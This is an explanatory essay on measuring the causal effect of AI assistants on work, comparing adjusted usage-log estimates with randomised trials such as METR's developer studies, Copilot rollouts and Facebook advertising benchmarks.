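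This can distinguish the two hidden worlds that produced identical logs. In the first, operators take unclear cases to the assistant, and it adds 14 to 30 points on hard cases, so the effect estimated using the message should be 6.8 to 13.2 points. In the second, stronger operators use the assistant most, and it subtracts 3 to 5 points on hard cases, so the estimated effect should be between −0.8 and 0. A sufficiently precise estimate of 8.0 would fit only the first.

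With 5,000 cases in each group, it isn't. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.775 points, which becomes 5.2 points after dividing by 0.15.

| Cases in each group | 95% interval around an estimate of 8.0 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | −2.1 to 18.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.0 to 16.0 |
| 16,400 | 2.4 to 13.6 |
| 128,000 | 6.0 to 10.0 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points, the organisation needs about 16,400 cases in each group. If operators always followed their random assignment, it would need about 370. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the rise in use, so if the message raised use by 30 points instead of 15, the trial would need about 4,100 cases in each group.

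These figures are for unrelated cases. If the organisation randomised operators instead of cases, it could need about five times as many cases, because results from the same operator tend to be similar. Randomising by case avoids most of this increase, but what operators learn on prompted cases can affect their decisions on unprompted ones.

### Withholding the assistant on a few cases

A more efficient design is to let operators ask for the assistant and refuse a small random share of the requests. If the software had refused 400 of the 4,000 requests in the invented log at random, and there were no hidden selection, operators would have got about 69% of the refused cases right and 76.6% of the others. The difference of 7.6 points is the effect on assisted cases (ATT), with an interval of about plus or minus 4.7 points. The analyst doesn't have to divide this difference by anything, because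 the operator wanted the assistant on every case in the comparison.

In the world of unclear cases, operators would get 59% of the refused cases right, which means the assistant raises accuracy by 17.6 points. In the world of stronger operators, they would get 79% right, which means it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. So 400 refusals could distinguish the two hidden worlds, even though a million more rows of the ordinary log could not. If the assistant adds 7.6 points, those refusals would lead to about 30 fewer right decisions.

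The organisation has to enforce refusals and record what operators do next. Some will paste the case into a public chatbot, and others will set it aside and try the assistant again the next day. Either way, the analyst should keep the case in the refused group. Where a wrong decision could kill someone, withholding a tool that people already believe helps may be unacceptable, even in a few cases.

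Estimates based on refusals may also overstate the gain for an organisation whose staff have never had an assistant. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues found that people who lost access to AI after about ten minutes performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

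### Outages and licences

An outage has the same limitation as planned withholding of the assistant, and it is less reliable in other ways. Software often fails when demand is high, and operators may also make more mistakes then, which would violate independence. If the same fault makes the case files unavailable, exclusion fails too. Operators may leave their hardest cases until the assistant comes back, so the analyst should include every case that arrived during the outage, whenever the operator finished it.

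Outages also tend to be short. If one affects 200 cases and use falls from 40% to zero, the interval for the ATT is about plus or minus 14 points, before allowing for anything else unusual about that day.

Licences usually provide more data. When an organisation hands them out in stages, people with early licences use the assistant more, and having a licence would lead few people to use it less. Independence depends on how managers chose the order. Drawing names at random satisfies it, and going alphabetically probably comes close. Giving licences first to keen teams or to teams with a backlog violates it. Exclusion fails if the licence comes with training or a higher output target.

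*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic recruited researchers who hadn't adopted coding agents, gave a random 400 of them two months of access, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access were more likely to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). They started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers.

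The 14% is a good estimate of the effect of offering access, but dividing it by the rise in use doesn't reliably estimate the effect of use. Even with the largest rise, 11 points, the division would mean that each person who used AI because of the offer started additional projects equal to 127% of the control group's average. A more likely explanation is that access also gave a better tool to people who would have used some form of AI anyway. That affected output in a way that a yes/no measure of use doesn't capture, so exclusion fails.

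The control group's use of AI also changes during such an experiment. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. As people without a licence find their own tools, the licence makes less difference to how much people use AI, and the estimate becomes less precise.

### A changed usage target

Some organisations set a minimum level of use, and a change in that minimum can look like a usable instrument. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches studied, 19 switched in July, 8 switched later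 in the year, and 15 kept the old target through December.

The timing of the switches seems to have been fairly haphazard. Headquarters hadn't looked at usage data before deciding, and the branches' recorded characteristics didn't predict when they switched. However, employees in branches that switched had previously sent an average of 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in the others. With so few branches, we can't tell whether this difference is real or due to chance. The study uses difference-in-differences, so a difference that stayed constant over time wouldn't bias it.

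| Outcome | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| Queries per employee per month | −28.7 (a 30% fall) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7, not significant |
| Monthly sales, for sales staff in eight branches | +7% |

The target is a poor instrument for use of the assistant because it badly violates the exclusion restriction. Under the higher target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task, and 12% of active employees' monthly totals were exactly 200. With the lower target, employees sent fewer pointless queries and had more time to sell, whether or not the assistant was useful. An analyst who used the target as an instrument would find that queries fell and sales rose, and would wrongly conclude that using the assistant reduces sales.

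The analysis still fails if it counts only work-related queries, because the lower target barely changed their number and so doesn't meet the relevance condition. The assumption that there are no defiers is also doubtful, because employees who had kept close to 200 queries sent fewer work-related ones after the change, while other employees sent more.

Instead of using the target this way, Gong and colleagues estimate the effect of lowering it, which their design suits well. Their data also give reason for caution about usage logs in general, since a third of the use recorded in this company's log had little to do with work.

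### Effects on chats the AI could not handle

Exclusion can also fail when access to an assistant changes how people do their other work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, using 680,676 customer-service chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly gave 302 of the workers an AI system that handled standard issues by itself, while the worker watched and could take over. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the AI.

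| Chats | Duration | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI | −16.8% | −0.412 |
| Not suitable for the AI | −1.8% | +0.091 |
| All | −3.2% | No significant change |

The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week didn't change significantly in any row.

The middle row covers chats that people handled from start to finish in both groups. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the AI had taken over some of their other work. Ratings on these chats rose by only 0.091, but the chats are 94.2% of the total. Weighted by volume, the rise adds about 0.09 to the average rating, and the fall of 0.412 on the AI's own chats subtracts about 0.02.

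Withholding the AI on random chats would have missed this benefit, because workers who have the AI for other chats also do better on the chats where it is withheld. Alibaba could measure the benefit only because it randomised workers and gave one group no AI at all. An organisation that expects this kind of spillover should randomise people or teams, even though this requires more cases.

Wang and colleagues also ask when a worker's intervention saves a failing chat, but here randomisation no longer ensures that the compared groups are alike. When the monitoring software handed a chat over because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in matched control chats. When it handed over a technical problem, ratings were about the same as in the matched chats. But a handover happens after the AI has started work, and nobody knows which control chats would have led to one.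 Matching on twelve recorded features can't ensure that the control customers were equally prone to frustration, so some of the 0.93 points may reflect the customers instead of the AI or the workers' response.

### The tasks that METR's developers kept back

People can also choose whether to take part, or which work to include, before the random draw. METR ran two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The second began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the second trial's data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

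| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, METR's two trials show that AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and may have sped them up slightly later that year. But between 30% and 50% of developers in the second trial said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

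Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If she withholds half of the tasks with the large saving from the random draw, the average over the 80 she submits is about 16%. The draw still makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, so 16% is correct for those tasks, but checking the groups for balance would not reveal the missing tasks.

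METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up. It notes that only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers include the most active users of AI. Treating the estimates as a lower bound assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most. Their judgment may be only roughly right, since participants in the first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

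After the draw, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was, which would bias the estimate even for the tasks that developers submitted. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

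METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It also proposed setting the same task for everyone, which would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit. A third proposal, randomising developers instead of tasks, would reduce the selection of tasks, but it would put off even more of the people who dislike working without AI and make the estimate less precise. METR also planned to use observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone.

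The problem is milder for an organisation that refuses a few percent of requests for the assistant, because it asks operators to give up much less than METR did, and operators who don't choose their own cases can't keep a case out of the data. They can still delay a case, or stop requesting the assistant if refusals annoy them.

### What METR has published since

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was phrased, and their speed by 3. METR doubts the size of these figures, and its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the survey also has a selection problem.

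*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

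The same month, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic that didn't involve randomisation. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

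### When the model changes after the trial

If a change of model can nearly double people's speed on a task, a trial of last year's assistant may be a poor guide to the effect of this year's. Few organisations can run a new trial for every update. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose running the new model on the cases from the old trial and using its answers to put bounds on how well people would have done with it.

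The method relies mainly on two assumptions. One is that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse result than a wrong one. The other is that people follow a model more readily if it is usually right on similar cases. A better record therefore improves results when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

Suppose a trial tested an old model that was right on 75% of cases, and the new model is right on 85% of the same cases. Suppose also that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

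| New model | Old model | Share of cases | Operators right with the old model | Operators right with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70% | 90% | 90% to 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 15% | 50% | 50% to 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 5% | 85% | 0% to 85% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10% | 45% | 0% to 45% |
| All cases | | 100% | 79.3% | 70.5% to 93.8% |

In the top row, both models give the same correct answer and operators trust the new one more, so they do at least as well as before. In the bottom row, both give the same wrong answer, so more trust can only lower operators' accuracy. Overall, the new model could raise their accuracy by as much as 14.5 points or lower it by almost 9, even though it is right more often than the old one. The range would be narrower if the trial had also tested a model that was more accurate than the new one and made some of the same mistakes, because operators'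 results with that model would set a minimum for their accuracy in those cases.

A trial of two or more models can also show that the assumptions are false. If people did better on average with the model that was wrong than with the one that was right, correct suggestions must sometimes do harm. Zhang and colleagues stress that passing such a test doesn't prove an assumption, which might still fail for a future model.

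The method works best for problems such as diagnosis, where someone can later establish the right answer for every case and the model's suggestion doesn't change it. It is harder to apply to a chat assistant, because the new model's responses would depend on what the operator would have asked it.

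## How well adjusted logs have matched randomised experiments

Researchers can check whether adjustment works by estimating an effect from data in which people chose for themselves, then comparing that estimate with one from a randomised experiment. They have done this since the 1980s in job training, advertising and medicine, and once for an AI assistant. The errors in the adjusted estimates range from negligible to several times the size of the effect.

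### Job training

The best-known comparison uses the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. Evaluators randomly assigned about half of the participants to training. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde kept the data on the trainees, replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, and tried to reproduce the trial's result with the regression methods of the time.

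*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that training raised annual earnings in the trial by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde tried seven regressions on six versions of the comparison group, for 42 estimates per sex. Many of the estimates were large and negative, with modest standard errors. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to identify the good ones.

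The survey members were very different from the trainees. Men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for those in the two surveys. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores to keep only the survey members who resembled trainees, and came close to the trial's result, but they used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known. Imbens and Xu reanalysed this subset with about ten methods, including doubly robust ones.

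| Comparison group | Gain in the trial | Raw difference | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, everyone | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial |
| First survey, comparable people only | $1,911 | $1,483 | All close to the trial |
| Second survey, everyone | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, comparable people only | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative, but imprecise |

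Dropping people who had no close counterpart brought the methods' estimates closer together in both surveys, but the estimates agreed with the trial only in the first. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which has no data on 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates are negative too.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test. They treated 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the remaining features, including 1974 earnings. Training came later, so the estimated effect should have been zero, but every method found a large loss with both surveys. The main estimates can still be right despite this failure, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings, which may be what the placebo analysis lacked. But a researcher without the trial would have had no good reason to trust the accurate ones. By contrast, a study of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before the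 win passed its placebo tests easily.

An organisation can run the same check on a usage log by treating operators' accuracy in the quarter before they first used the assistant as the outcome, and adjusting for their accuracy in earlier quarters. This requires results from at least two periods before adoption.

A method can estimate the average effect accurately and still make large errors about who benefits. With the first survey, one method's average matched the trial almost exactly, but its estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 for estimates from the trial data. An organisation that uses a log to decide which operators should get the assistant relies on estimates for different kinds of operator, which are less dependable than the average.

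### Advertising and sharing on Facebook

Online logs are closer to assistant logs, because one system records both groups in the same way. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 experiments in which Facebook withheld a campaign's ads from a random control group. Some of the other users saw the ads and some didn't, depending on how much they used Facebook and which ads its auction chose for them. The researchers compared these two sets of users, adjusted for their recorded features, and checked the estimate against the experiment's result. In half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three with every method they used.

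Better methods and more data did not solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 features per user. The table gives the median increase for three stages of a purchase.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
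| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

People who spend a lot of time online on a given day are more likely both to see an ad and to buy something. Facebook's ad auction also favours users the company expects to respond. Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can therefore overstate the ad's effect. The same kind of error would arise if an engineer used an assistant most in weeks without meetings.

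Eckles and Bakshy (2021) had much more success in *Bias and High-Dimensional Adjustment in Observational Studies of Peer Effects*. They asked whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it themselves. Their benchmark was an experiment that randomly hid some of these posts and included 220 million observations. They then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million observations of people who, for other reasons, hadn't seen such a post.

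The raw comparison overstated the effect by 320%, and adjusting for demographics barely reduced that bias. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it, which would leave an overstatement of about 29%. A model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

A likely reason adjustment worked here but not in the advertising studies is that a person's past sharing is a good guide to what they would share anyway, while past behaviour is a weaker guide to whether someone will buy a particular product this week. The number of columns doesn't explain the difference, since the advertising data had more. Eckles and Bakshy caution that their result may not extend to rare or new behaviours.

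The closest equivalent in a usage log is each operator's past accuracy on the same kind of case. Adjusting for it can correct for differences in skill, but not for an operator's doubt about a particular case. Capturing that doubt would require a record made before the operator chose whether to use the assistant, such as a confidence rating.

### Medical claims

In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues tested how closely studies of insurance claims could reproduce the results of 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

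| Trials | Correlation between the two sets of results | Claims estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| 16 that the claims data could copy closely | 0.93 | 88% |
| 16 that they couldn't | 0.53 | 50% |

The 88% figure is about as high as anyone could expect. If two unbiased studies are equally precise, one study's estimate falls inside the other's 95% interval about 83% of the time, because both contain chance error. The share would approach 95% if the claims study were much larger than the trial.

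So some of the apparent failures of adjustment came from studying a different question, such as the drug's effect in patients who took it for less time than those in the trial. However, the team divided the trials into these two groups after the main analysis, which makes the contrast less certain. Many of the studies also compared two drugs for the same condition. Doctors' reasons for choosing between similar drugs probably have less to do with a patient's prospects than their reasons for treating at all. By the same logic, a log may be more reliable for comparing two assistants than for comparing an assistant with none, unless operators save one assistant for difficult work.

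### One coding assistant, estimated both ways

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of estimate for the same developers and the same AI assistant. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 mainly completed code as people typed. Developers could still choose whether to use it, and around 30% to 40% never tried it.

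The log-based estimate uses difference-in-differences, comparing developers before and after they chose to start using the assistant. The experimental estimate uses random access as an instrument for adoption. Both give the effect of adoption on weekly pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

| Company | Developers | From chosen adoption | From random access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +7.6% (2.5) | +27.4% (12.9) |
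| Accenture | 320 | +52.7% (9.5) | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | +1.7% (2.5) | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | +6.2% (1.7) | +26.1% (10.3) |

An organisation with only the log would have reported a precise estimate of a 6% gain, about a quarter of the experimental figure. But the experimental interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so the two combined results could be barely compatible. At Accenture, the log estimate was larger than the experimental one. Developers there had averaged only 0.13 pull requests a week, so a rise of 53% means about one more pull request every 15 weeks.

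The two methods estimate effects for different people, so the differences between their results don't directly measure hidden selection. The experiment gives the effect on developers who adopted because they got access. Difference-in-differences gives the average effect on all adopters, provided their output would otherwise have changed in parallel with everyone else's. Under that assumption, as Cui and colleagues explain, developers who adopted because they got access gained more than the average adopter at Microsoft and less at Accenture.

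One possible reason is how the companies encouraged developers to use Copilot. Accenture held training sessions and asked managers to promote it, so some developers may have adopted it to please their managers. Microsoft only sent emails, which Cui and colleagues think left more room for developers to adopt it because they expected to benefit. Another possible reason is that developers' output would not have moved in parallel without Copilot, for example if some started using it at the beginning of busy projects.

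Timing could matter too, because the log-based regression continues after the control groups got access and so partly compares new adopters with colleagues who already use Copilot. If the gain grows with practice, this comparison lowers the log-based estimate. The log-based gain was 2% in the first three months after adoption and 11% later. The experimental estimate was about 32% in both periods, but it was too imprecise to show whether the gain grew.

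The experimental benchmark is also uncertain. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and some usage records were missing. Including this experiment would lower the combined experimental result from 26% to 21%.

Randomly refusing a few requests for the assistant would give a cleaner test, because the trial and the log would then both estimate the effect on assisted cases (ATT).

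### Trials and logs of different coding tools

Other comparisons draw on studies of different people. Demirer and colleagues matched developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 with similar developers from a year earlier, and describe their results as consistent with the three companies' trials. The agreement is less clear when each outcome is compared with the corresponding outcome in the trials.

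| Outcome | Matched public logs | Combined trials |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (2.9) | +14% (10.0) |
| Pull requests | +11% (2.7) | +26% (10.3) |

The log-based figure is higher than the trials' figure for commits and lower for pull requests. The percentages are also calculated differently. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's own percentage change, so a developer with one commit a week counts as much as one with a hundred. The gain was 85% in the least active quarter of developers and 21% in the most active. The trials express the change as a percentage of the group's average output.

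Demirer and colleagues also applied their method to two products without AI. Commits were 23% higher in the long run after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. They were 14% higher after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, which Demirer and colleagues describe as no long-run effect. They treat the Docker figure as an upper bound on the bias from adopting a tool during a busy period, because Docker itself may raise output. The bound is much smaller than the 109% they estimate for newer coding agents, but it is well over half of the 36% they estimate for Copilot. If the whole 23% were bias, the Copilot effect would be about 13%, close to the trials' figure for commits.

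Studies' results can also match by accident. Microsoft's logs show a 24% gain from command-line agents in 2026, close to the trials' 26%, but the 24% measures what a newer tool added for engineers who already had Copilot. METR's first trial, which tested early-2025 tools, found a slowdown.

Randomised workplace trials also disagree with each other. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite *Dear Diary*, a 2025 trial by Butler, Suh and colleagues, as finding no significant change in merged pull requests. They say the same of a 2024 report by Cui's team. But a null result from one trial is weak evidence that a tool has no effect. The interval for the Microsoft trial alone runs from about 2% to 53%, so a second trial of the same size could easily fail to detect a real gain of 20%.

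### AI tools in clinics

Researchers have studied AI-assisted colonoscopy both in trials and in ordinary practice. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, pooled 21 randomised trials covering 18,232 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.0% of patients when they used AI and 35.9% when they did not, a ratio of 1.24 (interval 1.16 to 1.33). Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled eight nonrandomised studies covering 9,782 patients and found rates of 44% with AI and 38% without it, a ratio of 1.11 (interval 0.97 to 1.28).

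The intervals overlap, so the two sets of studies may not disagree. If the benefit is smaller in ordinary practice, hidden selection is only one possible reason. Another is that doctors in a trial know researchers are watching and may pay more attention to the software's alerts.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two tools that draft clinical notes, or to neither. One tool cut the time spent writing notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. These results are much closer to the small difference between users and non-users among 3,442 physicians than to the 28.8% fall reported for 19 frequent users, but the studies involved different products and physicians.

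No study appears to have estimated the same tool's effect on the same clinicians using both adjusted logs and a randomised experiment. The mammography studies PRAIM and MASAI don't provide this comparison, because they tested different products.

### Calibrating a large log with a small trial

An organisation can run its own comparison on a few cases and use it to correct the rest of the log. In the invented log, for example, operators might use the assistant for unclear cases, while the software randomly blocks a tenth of their requests.

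| Refused cases | Number | Success rate predicted from unassisted cases | Actual success rate | Error in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 90% | 90% | None |
| Hard | 280 | 60% | 46% | 14 points too high |

The log therefore understates the assistant's gain on assisted hard cases by 14 points, with an interval of about plus or minus 6.5 points.

Applying this correction to the same cases just returns the trial's own result. The correction is useful in other offices or later months where nobody refuses requests. If another office's log shows a gain of 8 points on assisted hard cases, the corrected figure is 22 points. This assumes that operators there choose cases in the same way, which a second small trial could check. The corrected figure still carries the uncertainty of plus or minus 6.5 points, however many cases the other office has.

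Comparing errors across many kinds of case may reveal their cause. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, define the error for each kind of case as the difference between the trial's average result and the log's. If an unrecorded factor affects the choice to use the assistant, the log's errors should be largest where that choice is hardest to predict, because the factor matters most there. If errors are larger where results are hard to predict, but not where use of the assistant is hard to predict, the trial and the log may cover different populations. The proofs assume a single hidden factor that is either present or absent and is unrelated to the recorded features. An organisation would need a trial large enough to estimate the error for many kinds of case.

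Analysts may also want to average a small trial with a large log to get a more precise answer. For two independent estimates of the same effect, the weight on the log that minimises the expected squared error is

weight on the log = s_T² / (s_T² + s_L² + b²)

where s_T and s_L are the standard errors of the trial and the log, and b is the log's bias. Suppose the trial's standard error is 2.4 points and the log's is 1.2. The log should get 80% of the weight if it has no bias, but only 5% if its bias is 10 points.

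The bias b is unknown, and a small trial measures it poorly. The difference between the log and trial estimates has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a test for bias would miss a true bias of 5 points about half the time. An analyst who missed it and gave the log 80% of the weight would keep 4 of those 5 points in the combined estimate. It is safer to base the weight on the largest bias that is still plausible given the trial. If the two estimates differ by 2 points, a bias of about 7 points is still plausible, and the log should get only about 10% of the weight.
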